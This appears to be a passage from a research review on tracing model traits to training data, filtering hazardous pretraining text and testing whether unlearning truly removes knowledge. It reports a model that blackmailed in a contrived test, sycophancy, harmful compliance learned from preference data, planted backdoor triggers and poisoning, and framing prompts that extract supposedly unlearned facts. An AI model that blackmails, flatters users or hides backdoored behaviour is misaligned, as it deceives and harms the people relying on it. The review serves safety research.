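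They represent a trait such as evil or sycophancy (flattering and agreeing with users) as a direction v in the model's activations at one layer. The trait's strength in a reply x is f_v(x), the sum of the reply's activations a(x), each multiplied by the matching number in v. The score of a training example z is then

score(z) = ∇f_v(x) · I(z)

I(z) is the influence of z on the weights, given by the influence function formula. The gradient ∇f_v(x) measures how the trait's strength changes with each weight. A high score therefore means training on z should move the weights in a direction that strengthens the trait. For the revenge answer, this method identified examples about conspiracy theories, criminality and historical oppression.

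Two shortcuts avoid most of this computation. The Vector Filter scores an example by the trait's strength in the training reply. Projection Difference subtracts from that score the trait's strength in the reply the model would have given by itself. Suppose there are two activations and v is (0.6, 0.8). A training reply with activations (3, 4) scores 5.0 on the Vector Filter, whatever the model's own reply would have been. If the model's own reply has activations (1, 2), its strength is 2.2, so the difference is 2.8 and the example would teach the model a good deal. If its own reply has activations (3, 3.5), its strength is 4.6 and the difference is only 0.4, because the model already answers almost that way.

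This distinction matters for the flattering chatbot. Kowal and colleagues used four fine-tuning datasets in which half the examples were benign and half contained extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code or mistakes in school mathematics. When they tried to reduce sycophancy in a Qwen model, Projection Difference worked best on the opinions and the medical advice. They suggest this is because the model was already somewhat sycophantic, and subtracting its own reply showed which examples would make it more so.

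In all four datasets, deleting the highest-scoring examples substantially lowered the trait, and Concept Influence did better than ordinary influence functions. The highest-scoring examples were also enough to cause the trait. Fine-tuning on all the insecure-code data gave an evil score near 1 on a scale of 0 to 100, while using only a small, high-scoring part gave a score about ten times as high. The Vector Filter sometimes failed completely on the mathematical mistakes, which look nothing like evil behaviour. These results are more encouraging than those for career advice, but half of the data were benign, so a good ranking could separate the benign half from the rest.

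Kowal and colleagues also tested a real dataset of conversations written by volunteers, 2–3% of them toxic. Fine-tuning a base model on all the English conversations raised its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3 and its score for following instructions from 38 to 67. Keeping only the 5% that the Vector Filter rated safest lowered the evil score to 0.8, removing about five sixths of the increase, and left the instruction score at 67. But the filtering deleted 95% of the data, and the evil score tended to rise with the amount of data anyway, so some of the improvement may have come from training on less. The evil score was also low even without filtering.

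### A harmful behaviour that nobody planted

Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) reports a more serious problem in real data. OLMo 2 7B, an earlier model in the OLMo family, refused certain harmful requests before it underwent preference training on about 378,000 pairs of replies, each with one reply marked as better. Afterwards it complied with those requests if they also included an instruction about format or length, a change no one had intended.

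To find the pairs responsible, Xiao and Aranguri took prompts that the model refused before the training stage and answered after it. They subtracted the activations for the refusal from those for the harmful answer and averaged the differences into one direction. For each training pair, they subtracted the activations for the worse reply from those for the better reply, then ranked the pairs by how closely the difference matched that direction. The top-ranked pairs contained requests for crude or explicit writing, where the reply marked as better complied and the other refused.

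Deleting the top 30,000 pairs, about 8% of the data, and repeating the preference training reduced the rate of harmful answers by 63%, with no loss in tests of mathematics and instruction following. Deleting the same number of pairs chosen by a language-model judge or a gradient-based method gave smaller reductions, although both methods did better for the smallest deletion tested.

Deleting 8% of the preference data achieved far more than deleting 20% of the bad career advice, which lowered the misalignment rate by only about a ninth. This is probably because the preference data taught opposing lessons. The lowest-ranked pairs taught the model to refuse, so deleting the highest-ranked pairs shifted the balance towards refusal. All the career advice was bad, so deleting some of it couldn't have the same effect.

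Swapping the "better" and "worse" labels on the top pairs worked better still, reducing harmful answers by 78% with a small loss in mathematics. The ridge formula may explain why. Suppose 1,000 examples support a tendency and 1,000 oppose it, so the weight is about 0.50. Deleting 600 of the supporting examples lowers the weight to 0.29. Turning those 600 into opposing examples lowers it to 0.20, because each one now counts against the tendency.

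The largest reduction in harmful answers, 84%, came from a cruder deletion. Twenty language models had written the replies in the dataset, and Goodfire removed every reply from the four worst. Xiao and Aranguri had used the same direction to identify these four models, so a record of which model wrote each reply would not have been enough to decide which replies to delete.

### Ordinary assistant habits

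The flattering chatbot is probably less like OLMo 2 than these results suggest, because refusing harmful requests seems unusually easy to change by deleting examples. In their main experiment, Rosser and Lee fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 25,000 examples and looked for the source of seven habits, including refusing harmful requests, putting text in bold, presenting both sides of a question, leaning towards liberal answers, and telling upset users that their feelings are valid. For each habit, they ranked the examples with the methods from their financial-advice test, deleted the top 10% or 25%, and retrained.

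For almost every habit, this worked no better than deleting the same number of examples at random. Only about 0.2% of the examples contained "valid" along with a word such as "feelings" or "concern", yet the model was just as likely to call feelings valid after the 10% deletion. Refusal was the clear exception. Training the model only on coding problems, or only on reasoning and science problems, also did not increase refusal at all. The other habits did appear after such training, some of them more weakly, even though the examples had nothing to do with politics or anyone's feelings.

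Rosser and Lee offer two explanations. The habits might be spread so thinly through all the examples that no ranking can isolate them. Or the model might already have learned to imitate a typical AI assistant, with all the usual habits, and any assistant-like training might bring out the whole character. They prefer the second. Before fine-tuning, OLMo 3 had gone through an intermediate training stage that included many assistant conversations. When they started from a version without that stage, deletion worked somewhat better, particularly for the remark about feelings, but still less well than they had expected.

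This is discouraging for the engineers, since telling people that their feelings are valid closely resembles flattery. However, Rosser and Lee adjusted only a small set of added weights and used about 1% of the full fine-tuning data, so the habits from the intermediate stage may have had more influence than they would in a normal training run.

Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?* compares deleting examples with replacing them. The researchers studied three traits of Gemini 3 Flash, which sometimes refused to believe that the year was 2026, sometimes resorted to blackmail in a contrived test, and expressed negative emotion when repeatedly told it was wrong. They fine-tuned the base model on 10,000 prompts from OLMo's training data. The doubt about the date and the blackmail both appeared when the answers were written by Gemini 3.1 Pro, a related model,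 but largely disappeared when the answers came from OLMo's training data and were written by other models. These two traits therefore came mainly from the answers, not from the prompts or the pretraining. Negative emotion was weaker with OLMo's prompts than with Gemini's own, but it depended little on which model had written the answers.

The researchers then looked for the prompts behind the date confusion and the blackmail. For 734 of the 10,000 prompts, an answer mentioned a date. When the researchers replaced only Gemini's answers to these prompts with OLMo's, the model no longer doubted the date. But when they deleted the 734 prompts instead, the doubt remained almost as strong. They found the same difference for blackmail between replacing the answers to the 540 prompts that involved role-play and deleting those prompts.

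The ridge formula suggests a reason. Suppose Gemini's other answers together support the trait only as much as ten direct examples would. If the developer deletes the direct examples, nothing opposes that remaining support, and the weight is still 10/11, or 0.91. If the developer replaces them with 734 answers that oppose the trait, the weight falls to 10/745, or 0.01. This is only an analogy, and Google DeepMind leaves open whether the remaining support comes from milder versions of the trait or from a general character that the answers share. Still, the analogy suggests that the engineers should replace flattering replies with candid ones instead of just deleting them. Yoon and colleagues would call this replacement alignment, not unlearning.

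### Partial discovery and planted triggers

In all of these cases the developers had at least a ranking of the whole dataset. Under partial discovery, they have identified only some of the bad examples, and the rest stay in the retain set. Goel and colleagues found that most forgetting methods, as well as retraining on the remaining data, failed to repair a model unless the developer had identified nearly all the corrupted examples. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) reports that existing methods start to fail quickly when the identified share falls below about 80%.

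The one partial exception was SSD, a method that weakens the weights most specific to the forget set. It removed the effect of one kind of planted trigger when it had only some of the poisoned images. This makes sense if all the poisoned images rely on the same weights, because a few images are then enough to locate those weights. Triantafillou and colleagues hope for this kind of generalization beyond the forget set, which retraining can't provide. A planted trigger is also highly regular, in the sense that Schoepf and colleagues use, whereas flattery takes many forms and may be harder to target.

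Knowing every poisoned example doesn't solve the problem either unless the developer retrains. The same 2026 paper cites Pawelczyk and colleagues (2025) for the finding that existing forgetting methods fail against deliberate corruption and large-scale poisoning. If the forget set is complete, retraining without it removes the cause by definition, but an approximation that uses less compute may not come close to the retrained model.

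Souly and colleagues found in 2025 that a small and nearly constant number of poisoned documents could plant a trigger for a hidden behaviour in a language model, whatever share of the training data they made up. This is compatible with the finding that 163 bad examples did nothing among 5,837 good ones, because a trigger is usually a phrase that appears nowhere else, so no good example counteracts it. In the ridge formula m is then zero, and the weight is n/(n + 1) however much clean data the developer adds. If the developer finds and deletes 80% of 250 poisoned examples, the remaining 50 still give a weight of 0.98.

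Unlike a behavior that needs a trigger, a general preference such as flattery can appear in any conversation, so ordinary conversations in the training data counteract it. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found that the strength of hidden preferences of this sort depended on the poisoned share of the data, not on the number of poisoned examples. Adding good data should therefore help more against flattery than against a triggered behavior. Deleting most of the bad examples helps against flattery only if enough good ones remain.

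### Traits with no visible trace in the data

In subliminal learning, unlike the cases above, someone reading the bad examples could not recognize them even in principle. Cloud and colleagues showed in 2025 that a model can acquire a trait from training data that appear unrelated to it. They used one model, the teacher, to produce training data for another, the student. When the teacher had a preference for owls and produced only strings of numbers, the student developed the same preference.

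A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a teacher model and a student model each have two weights, all starting at 0. In each model, the first weight alone sets the strength of its preference for owls, and the sum of the two weights determines the numbers it writes. Raising the teacher's first weight to 1 gives it a preference for owls, but also raises the sum to 1 and so changes the numbers it writes. The student then trains to write the same numbers as the teacher. Each training step raises both of the student's weights equally, because both affect the sum equally, and they finish at 0.5 each. The student's preference for owls is now half as strong as the teacher's, although it trained only on numbers.

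The calculation depends on the student's weights serving the same functions as the teacher's. In a different model, the numbers might depend on weights that have no effect on the preference for owls, so the student could learn to copy the numbers without picking up the preference. Similarly, Cloud and colleagues found that the effect was strong when teacher and student came from the same base model, and almost vanished when they trained a Qwen model on data from GPT-4o.

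The shared-base-model condition offers limited reassurance, because developers often train a new version of a model on text from an earlier version, and the two may well share a base model. Traits can also pass between different base models by other means. Traits transferred between Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, which start from different weights, and Google DeepMind takes this as evidence that subliminal learning was not responsible. Draganov and colleagues also passed hidden preferences between different model families, and none of the data filters they tested reliably stopped this.

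Subliminal learning poses a problem for Triantafillou and colleagues' definition of unlearning. Their reference model is trained without S_full, the complete set of examples that capture a behaviour. No string of numbers shows a preference for owls, so if people choose S_full by reading the examples, it will be empty and the reference model will still have the preference. If S_full instead means the examples that cause the behaviour, it contains every string the teacher wrote. That forget set is complete, but a developer can identify it only by knowing where the data came from.

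Developers sometimes have records of which model wrote each training example. The OLMo 2 developers knew which model had written each reply, so Xiao and Aranguri could delete the replies from four models at once. For text collected from the web, a developer usually can't tell whether a model wrote a passage, or which one did.

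## Whether leaving out hazardous text removes the hazardous ability

Repeating a short fine-tuning run takes little compute, but dangerous knowledge comes mostly from pretraining, which takes much more compute to repeat. Developers can avoid repeating it by filtering hazardous text out of the data before training starts.

Filtering is also the cleanest test of whether an ability depends on a particular body of text. The filtered model is the retraining reference for the documents left out. If the filter removed every document on a topic, the model is also the reference in Triantafillou and colleagues' definition of unlearning. Any hazardous ability the filtered model still has must come from text the filter missed or from text that isn't hazardous.

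### Models that never read the virology papers

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. They trained one on ordinary text and the others on the same text after filtering out documents related to biological weapons. The filtering targeted the expert-level but not directly dangerous biology that the WMDP benchmark tests.

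The filter has two stages. The first uses a list of technical terms that rarely appear in ordinary text, which a language model compiled from the biology papers in WMDP's forget set. Any training document with fewer than two of these terms passes without further checks, and about 92% of the pretraining documents did. The rest go to a small classifier, which should remove a paper on how a virus spreads but keep a reminder to cover your mouth when you cough. The classifier's labelled examples were nearly all scientific papers, so the researchers also had a language model rewrite them as lectures, exams and articles so that it would recognize the same content in other kinds of text. The filtering used less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

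In the strictest version, O'Brien and colleagues skipped the classifier and removed every document the word list flagged. This was about 8% of the documents in pretraining and 9% in a shorter final stage that used more specialized text. They repeated some of the remaining text so that the filtered models trained on the same amount as the others.

A model can score 46% on WMDP's biology questions by always choosing the longest answer, which made the models harder to test. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a second format that compares the probability the model assigns to each answer, without ever showing the options together.

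| Filter in pretraining | Filter in final stage | Multiple choice | Options not shown | General knowledge and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Word list | Word list | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Word list | Both stages | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Both stages | Both stages | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

When models couldn't see the answer options, filtering reduced their hazard score to about the level of guessing. It had little effect on their general average. On multiple-choice questions, the filtered models still scored about ten points above the 25% expected from guessing, so 25% is too low a target for making a model resemble one that never read the hazardous text. Circuit breaking, which scrambles a finished model's activations on hazardous text, produced slightly lower multiple-choice scores than filtering. This suggests that it does something other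 than restore ignorance.

O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on the missing subject for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, using WMDP's forget set, which includes papers behind the test questions. The filtered models resisted relearning for more than ten times as long as models protected by the best post-training methods. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text did not change the filtered models' hazard scores, but it quickly undid circuit breaking.

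This durability makes sense if the missing content is a collection of separate facts. As in the ridge regression example, learning one fact doesn't raise the weight of another. A model that never learned a thousand facts about viruses has to learn each of them, and two passes through the papers may not be enough. This explanation is an inference from the result, as the experiment didn't track individual facts.

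O'Brien and colleagues don't claim the protection is strong in absolute terms. The fine-tuning took about 17 hours on two processors, and anyone able to run a hundred steps could run thousands. They expect the main obstacle to be getting good training text, particularly for knowledge more dangerous than WMDP covers.

### When the prompt supplies the missing facts

A filtered model can still use hazardous information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues generated 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers and tested the models with and without the abstract in the prompt. With the abstract, both the filtered models and the unfiltered model did well. Filtering had removed stored facts but, as Bogen and colleagues would expect, left the ability to read a scientific abstract and answer questions from it.

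Circuit breaking made models worse at answering even when the abstract contained the answer, so the two defences complement each other. But no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning when the abstract was also in the prompt.

This weakness can be useful to a company that runs a model on its own computers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the company could connect the filtered model to a database of sensitive papers for trusted users, such as virologists, and deny everyone else access. This control doesn't work for a downloaded model, because its users can supply any papers they have.

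### Filtering words instead of documents

A document filter has to keep or discard a whole page. One page in the data that Rathi and Radford (2026) used in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* praises a hydroponic farm for saving water and mentions in passing that it keeps out *E. coli* and salmonella. A document filter can't remove the mention of bacteria without also losing the text about farming. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) says filtering involves an unavoidable trade-off between missing dangerous content and losing useful content, and proposes instead confining the dangerous content to parts of the model that can be removed.

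Rathi and Radford remove only the relevant tokens from the training data. A model can learn a surprising amount from a short passage. GPT-2, an early language model, for example, picked up some basic French from scraps quoted in English pages. Because their own models were too small to have dangerous abilities, Rathi and Radford tried to remove knowledge of medicine while keeping knowledge of biology.

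They tested two versions of the filter. With loss masking, the model still reads the medical words as context but does not train to predict them. Removal also replaces the words with a neutral marker, so the model never reads them. Masking keeps the sentence intact but lets the model learn something about the medical words from their surroundings.

To label tokens, Rathi and Radford used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's activations into features that people can often interpret. They found 600 features related to medicine and labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them, or if it stood next to a medical token and activated one. Labelling a whole training set this way would take too much compute, so they used the labels to train a classifier that needs less. The classifier reads the text on both sides of a word, because "virus" can belong to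 medicine or to computer security.

They then trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights and measured the effect as lost computation. The largest model trained with token removal predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. Both effects grew with model size. The 1/7,000 figure is probably less precise than it looks, because the models spanned only about a hundredfold range of computation, and matching the filtered model to an unfiltered one would seem to require extrapolating below the smallest of them.

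Masking acts directly on prediction loss, so that measure could also exaggerate masking's effect. But the filtered models did badly on other tests too, scoring close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. When the models answered health questions in their own words, another language model rated answers from the token-filtered models about ten times lower for correctness. One answer described bone cysts as "a type of bacteria".

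### What filtering costs nearby subjects

Biology scores fell slightly, while scores in other sciences and the humanities did not noticeably change. In models with 521 million weights, token filtering harmed the prediction of biology text less than document filtering that removed medicine equally well. A later experiment suggests this advantage is smaller. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medicine from models of up to about a billion weights and measured the models' loss on exam questions, which is higher when the correct answers are assigned lower probability. With either kind of filter, loss rose a quarter to a third as much for biology questions as for medical ones.

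When Rathi and Radford deliberately flipped some of the filtering classifier's labels, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. A developer can compensate by filtering more aggressively, because a large model may still learn the useful material well enough from what remains. However, this lowers performance on everything to some extent.

The experiments appear to differ on how much training it takes to restore knowledge that filtering removed. Glarou and Jaggi's document-filtered model, with a billion weights, needed only about 100,000 tokens of medical text, roughly the length of a novel, to predict such text as well as the unfiltered model. O'Brien and colleagues' models resisted 300 million tokens of further training. The most likely reason is that the experiments measured recovery differently. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by learning their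 common vocabulary and style, but it needs a particular fact to answer a question about a particular virus. The models also differ in size and training, so this explanation is only probable.

Glarou and Jaggi raised the requirement about twentyfold, to 2.1 million tokens, by also running gradient ascent on some of the removed documents periodically throughout pretraining. The resulting model is no longer a retraining reference, because the developer has trained it against medical text instead of just leaving that text out. Someone who wants a model to resist tampering may prefer this method, but it doesn't show how much resistance comes from leaving the text out alone.

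### Teaching a filtered model to refuse

Filtering could make a model harder to control. A model that has never read about a danger might not recognize a dangerous question. Earlier researchers found that models trained on less toxic text were sometimes worse at detecting toxicity and harder to train to respond properly.

Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their largest models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary requests, then tested them on new questions of both kinds. The model with medical tokens removed refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing other requests notably more often. The model trained with masking refused slightly less often than the unfiltered one. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

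They suggest that the model trained with tokens removed only has to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones, which is easier than judging whether familiar words form an insult. In line with this, filtered models could distinguish medical text from other text but struggled to distinguish neurology from infectious disease. A developer could therefore train such a model to refuse the whole missing subject, but would have trouble teaching it to answer questions about one part of the subject and refuse the rest.

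### Kimi K3.1 Pro

The results for medicine and biology come from small models and tests of knowledge. In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI published a comparison using a much larger model and a practical task. It wanted to release the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro without giving freely available models more ability to carry out cyberattacks than the best existing systems have. According to ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), the company removed cyber-related data from the training text and from the tasks used for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that succeeded. It kept general programming material.

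Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, describes how Moonshot measured the effect. Its in-house test gives the model the source code and compiled version of real software with a recently disclosed flaw, along with a short hint, and counts a task as solved if the model produces a working attack within three attempts. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results:

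| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro trained with the cyber data | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro as released, without the cyber data | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

NIST, the US standards agency, had measured Kimi K3 at 32% on ExploitBench, another test of the ability to develop attacks. The tests differ, so the close agreement may be a coincidence, but it makes a moderate starting point believable.

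The new training raised the score by 57 points with the cyber data and by 48 without it, so removing the data prevented only about a sixth of the increase. Percentages may understate the data's effect near the top of the scale, where there is little room to improve, but odds allow for this. K3 solved 0.5 tasks for each one it failed, the released model, which was trained without the cyber data, solved 4.3, and the model trained with the data solved 9.5. Training without the cyber data thus multiplied K3's odds by more than 8, and including the data multiplied them by a further 2.2. The filter still made a real difference, since the released model fails twice as many tasks as the model trained with the cyber data, but it left most of the improvement in place.

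### An incomplete filter or a general skill

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as Kimi K3 with much more training added. Maier reports that the company removed security data from that added training, which included an intermediate stage as well as reinforcement learning. The model still had whatever K3 had learned about security in its original pretraining. It is therefore a retraining reference for the security data in the later stages, but not for hacking as a whole. Some security material may also have passed through the filter, because ordinary programming data contain many bug reports and corrections.

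However, K3 already had its old knowledge when it scored 33%, so something in the later training must have helped raise the score to 81%. Moonshot had traced the growth in hacking ability to security content in the intermediate stage and security tasks in reinforcement learning. If its filter caught most of both, its comparison suggests that they accounted for the smaller part of that growth.

Ordinary programming is a likely source of the rest. Attacking a program and fixing its bugs both involve reading unfamiliar code, working out what it will do with unusual input, running it, interpreting the failure and trying again. Reinforcement learning on programming tasks strengthens these skills even if no task mentions security. Moonshot's test also gives the model the source code and a hint, much as O'Brien and colleagues gave their models the abstract, so a lack of stored facts matters less.

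Under the ridge formula, the same deletion can remove a fact entirely but weaken a skill only slightly. Suppose 1,000 security documents support a fact that appears nowhere else. Deleting them all lowers the fact's weight from 0.999 to 0. Now suppose the documents support a skill, and ordinary programming text supports it as much as 20 such documents would. Deleting the 1,000 documents then lowers the skill's weight from 0.999 to 20/21, or about 0.95.

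Both explanations may be right. Better programming could have helped the model use security facts that it already had from K3 but couldn't use before. Training a programming model from scratch without any security text would separate the two explanations. A high score would point to general skill, and a low one to knowledge left over from K3.

Model size is another possible reason for the contrast with biology. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, about 400 times as many as the models in *Deep Ignorance*. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as models grew, but they warn that the trend could reverse if very capable models can learn a dangerous ability from the few examples the filter misses. In that case, filtering might also work less well for biology in a model as large as Kimi K3.

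### Which hazards depend on facts

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small number of documents, but works poorly for tendencies such as toxicity, which a model can show without any particular knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly finds that filtering seems more effective for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours. Hacking doesn't fit neatly into either group, because it is a capability rather than a tendency, but much of it seems to be a skill that many kinds of text support. This view of hacking is an inference from one company's comparison on its own test.

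The expert biology in WMDP and the medicine in exam questions behave like bodies of facts. A model can't work out how a virus mutated in a particular experiment by general reasoning, so it won't know this if the filter removes the papers that report it. Developing an attack on a program is more like a general skill, at least when the program's code is available.

Most real hazards probably depend on both specific facts and general abilities. An attack on a computer system may depend on knowing about one obscure flaw, and filtering the training data could keep a model from learning about it. Work on a biological weapon would require planning and troubleshooting as well as facts. WMDP's questions don't test such abilities, and O'Brien and colleagues' small models would have had little of them. A score near chance on virology questions is therefore weaker evidence of safety for a filtered model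 that reasons well and can search the web than it is for those small models.

One way to estimate how much a hazardous ability depends on the removed information is to test a filtered model with and without that information in its prompt. If the model succeeds only with the information, the filter has removed facts that the ability needs. If it succeeds either way, the model can get the ability from other sources, and a stricter filter on the same subject may not help much.

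To remove a skill with that kind of support, the developer would have to give up some of the model's usefulness. K3.1 Pro solved 65.7% of the tasks on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming agents, almost as many as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which solved 66.4%. To bring K3.1 Pro's hacking score back down to 33%, Moonshot would probably have had to leave out much of the programming training that produced its Terminal-Bench score.

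## Whether hazardous knowledge can be removed after training

Developers can filter out hazardous text only before training. Anyone who finds a hazardous ability in a finished model, or downloads a model someone else trained, has to work with the existing weights. Methods such as RMU and negative preference optimization (NPO) can lower a model's score on hazardous questions to near chance. But a low score doesn't show whether the model has lost the facts or still has them and no longer gives them in its answers, so researchers have had to design tests that distinguish the two.

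### Retraining on some facts and asking about others

The obvious test is to train the model a little further and see whether the removed content comes back. This training shouldn't include the facts being tested, because even a model that never had them could learn them from it. In 2024, Deeb and Roger proposed splitting the removed facts into two groups, retraining the model on the first, and testing it only on the second. The facts have to be independent. For example, learning 800 people's birthdays doesn't help anyone guess another 200. If the retrained model gets the second group right, that information was probably still in its weights after the removal.

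A small formula shows what the test can distinguish. Suppose a model's tendency to state fact i is

g × wᵢ

where wᵢ is a weight for that fact alone and g is a gate that all 1,000 facts share. Before unlearning, g and every wᵢ equal 1. One method lowers g to 0.1 and leaves the facts' own weights at 1. Another leaves g at 1 and lowers every wᵢ to 0. Both models now rarely state any of the facts. But when someone retrains the first model on 800 facts, all 800 push g back up, and the other 200 facts return with it. In the second model, retraining has to rebuild 800 separate weights, and the other 200 stay at 0.

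Real models behaved much more like the first. For facts learned in pretraining, Deeb and Roger recovered 88% of the accuracy that the models had before unlearning, but this figure includes lucky guesses. If a model originally scored 64% on four-option questions, where guessing alone gives 25%, retraining would have brought it back to about 56%. It would then have regained 31 of the 39 points above guessing, or about 80%.

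Retraining can also teach a model to guess better on multiple-choice questions. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, later used the same kind of retraining test on WMDP's cybersecurity questions. Among the questions on which retraining raised accuracy, the right answer was the longest option 52% of the time, compared with 14% for the rest. Some of the recovered accuracy may therefore come from learning to pick long answers, which a model that never had the facts could also learn to do.

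Deeb and Roger's results also suggest that unlearning looks more robust when the model learned the facts in late fine-tuning rather than in pretraining. This is a reason for caution about benchmarks such as TOFU, where researchers fine-tune a model on facts about invented authors just before making it forget those facts.

### Two ways of hiding an answer

Researchers have proposed many methods for removing hazardous knowledge since 2024, but most of those tested recently appear to leave it in the model. Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025) report in *Erase or Hide?* that widely used methods produce only "shallow alignment", so later training brings back much of the content. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), working in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, examined publicly available models that had unlearned WMDP's cybersecurity material.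 They compared individual neurons before and after unlearning. (A neuron here is a small unit that switches on for certain text and then adds a fixed pattern to the model's activations.) They conclude that most of the methods appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese press account of the researchers' work, reports that some of the unlearned models scored close to 25% on the usual multiple-choice test. The researchers also removed the lettered options and compared the probability each model assigned to the text of each answer. By this measure, 14 of the 23 models still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

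A score of more than half is well above the quarter that guessing would give. But a model that never read about computer security would probably also score above a quarter, and 新智元 gives no figure for such a model.

The evidence from the neurons is harder to dismiss. In several of the unlearned models, returning a few dozen of the roughly 460,000 neurons to their earlier state made some of the suppressed answers rank first again. So small a group, about one neuron in ten thousand, is unlikely to have held all those facts by itself, which suggests that the rest of the network had kept most of what it needed to give those answers.

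Shone and Dunlap describe two ways in which the models' knowledge was hidden. In one, which they compare to a backdoor, text about computer security triggers activity that disrupts the model's later processing, while other text does not. The methods that looked most successful in the usual test worked this way. RMU's training procedure is designed to have a similar effect, since it sends the activations for hazardous text to an arbitrary point.

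The other way is to block the answer just before the model outputs it, as gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO (a simplified version of NPO) and TAR all did. The models seemed to reach the right answer partway through their layers and then suppressed it near the end. Some neurons that were active on all kinds of text became 3 to 50 times as active, and in TAR the increase reached several hundred times. The result for TAR is disappointing because its training simulates attempts to restore the knowledge so that the model will resist them.

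Two other unlearning methods, K-FADE and CUT, had shifted the activations for security questions in one common direction. When the researchers cancelled this shift, the share of questions with the right answer ranked first rose from 32–47% to 72–84%. A single shift that suppresses hundreds of answers closely resembles the shared gate g.

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, found hidden answers on three other tests: TOFU, the news benchmark MUSE, and WMDP as a whole. At every layer, they trained a small decoder on part of the forget set to turn activations into text, then tested it on questions from the rest. Asked the year of a stag party mentioned in a news article, a model that had unlearned the article with NPO answered 2004, but a decoder a few layers before the output gave the correct year, 2005. RMU had seemed safe when earlier researchers looked for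 hidden knowledge with linear classifiers, but it leaked badly under the new decoders, which can write out a full answer.

They also prove that a model's activations can contain information that its outputs don't reveal. The last layer gives every possible next token a score, and only the differences between scores affect the probabilities. Scores of 12 and 11, for example, give the same probabilities as scores of 2 and 1. A part of the activations that raises all the scores equally can therefore carry any amount of information without changing the output.

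Their own method, PARS, trains the model against such decoders so that they recover less from its activations. On the news benchmark, they compared PARS with SAM, an earlier method designed to withstand relearning. After relearning, the PARS model scored 61% lower than the SAM model for reproducing the articles' wording but only 19% lower for knowing their contents. As with the paraphrases in the TOFU experiments, removing exact wording seems to be easier than removing the facts it states.

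### How a model can pass one test and fail another

*Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026), a study from Microsoft and the University of Massachusetts Amherst, suggests that the standard comparison with a retrained model doesn't catch all this. The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, on TOFU's 200 invented authors, with 20 questions for each, and then made it unlearn 2, 10 or 20 of them. Three methods, NPO, SimNPO and AltPO (which also rewards plausible alternative answers), scored between 0.919 and 0.999 on forget quality, TOFU's measure of similarity to a model retrained without those authors.

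The researchers then took the models that had unlearned two authors and tried to get the 40 answers out of them. Another language model used eight kinds of framing, such as role-play and claims of authority, to write prompts, and revised the ones that failed. A third model rated each response from 0 to 1 for how much of the true answer it revealed, and the researchers counted any score above 0.2 as a leak.

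| Model | Forget quality | Responses that leaked |
|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% |
| "Unprotected base model" | – | 87.5% |

The two measures can disagree so much partly because forget quality is a p-value. For each question, TOFU calculates the probability a model assigns to some wrong answers relative to the right one. This gives 40 values for the unlearned model and 40 for the retrained one. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds the cutoff where the two models differ most in how many values fall below it. The p-value is the chance of a difference at least that large if both sets of values came from the same distribution.

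A score of 0.919 means that the largest difference was 5 questions out of 40. With so few questions, the difference would have to reach 13 before the p-value fell below the customary 0.05, so a high score means only that a small test found no difference. The test also doesn't account for which question each value belongs to, so two models could pass as identical even if they favour the truth on different questions.

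Forget quality is also based on the probabilities the model assigns to prepared answers, whereas the leakage test is based on the text it writes. Prompts that asked for the answer almost directly still succeeded 77.5% to 82.5% of the time, so clever framing may not be the main reason for the leaks.

But the leakage figures are hard to interpret because nobody can say how much of the "leaked" information a model could have guessed. In the paper's main example, SimNPO's model correctly gives Kuwait City as the birthplace of an author named Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti. A model trained without any data about him might well give the same answer. The automatic judge also makes mistakes. It gave a leakage score of 0.739 to the answer that his parents were an architect and a journalist, although in TOFU they are a florist and a game developer. A human reader who checked ten responses agreed with the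 judge on seven.

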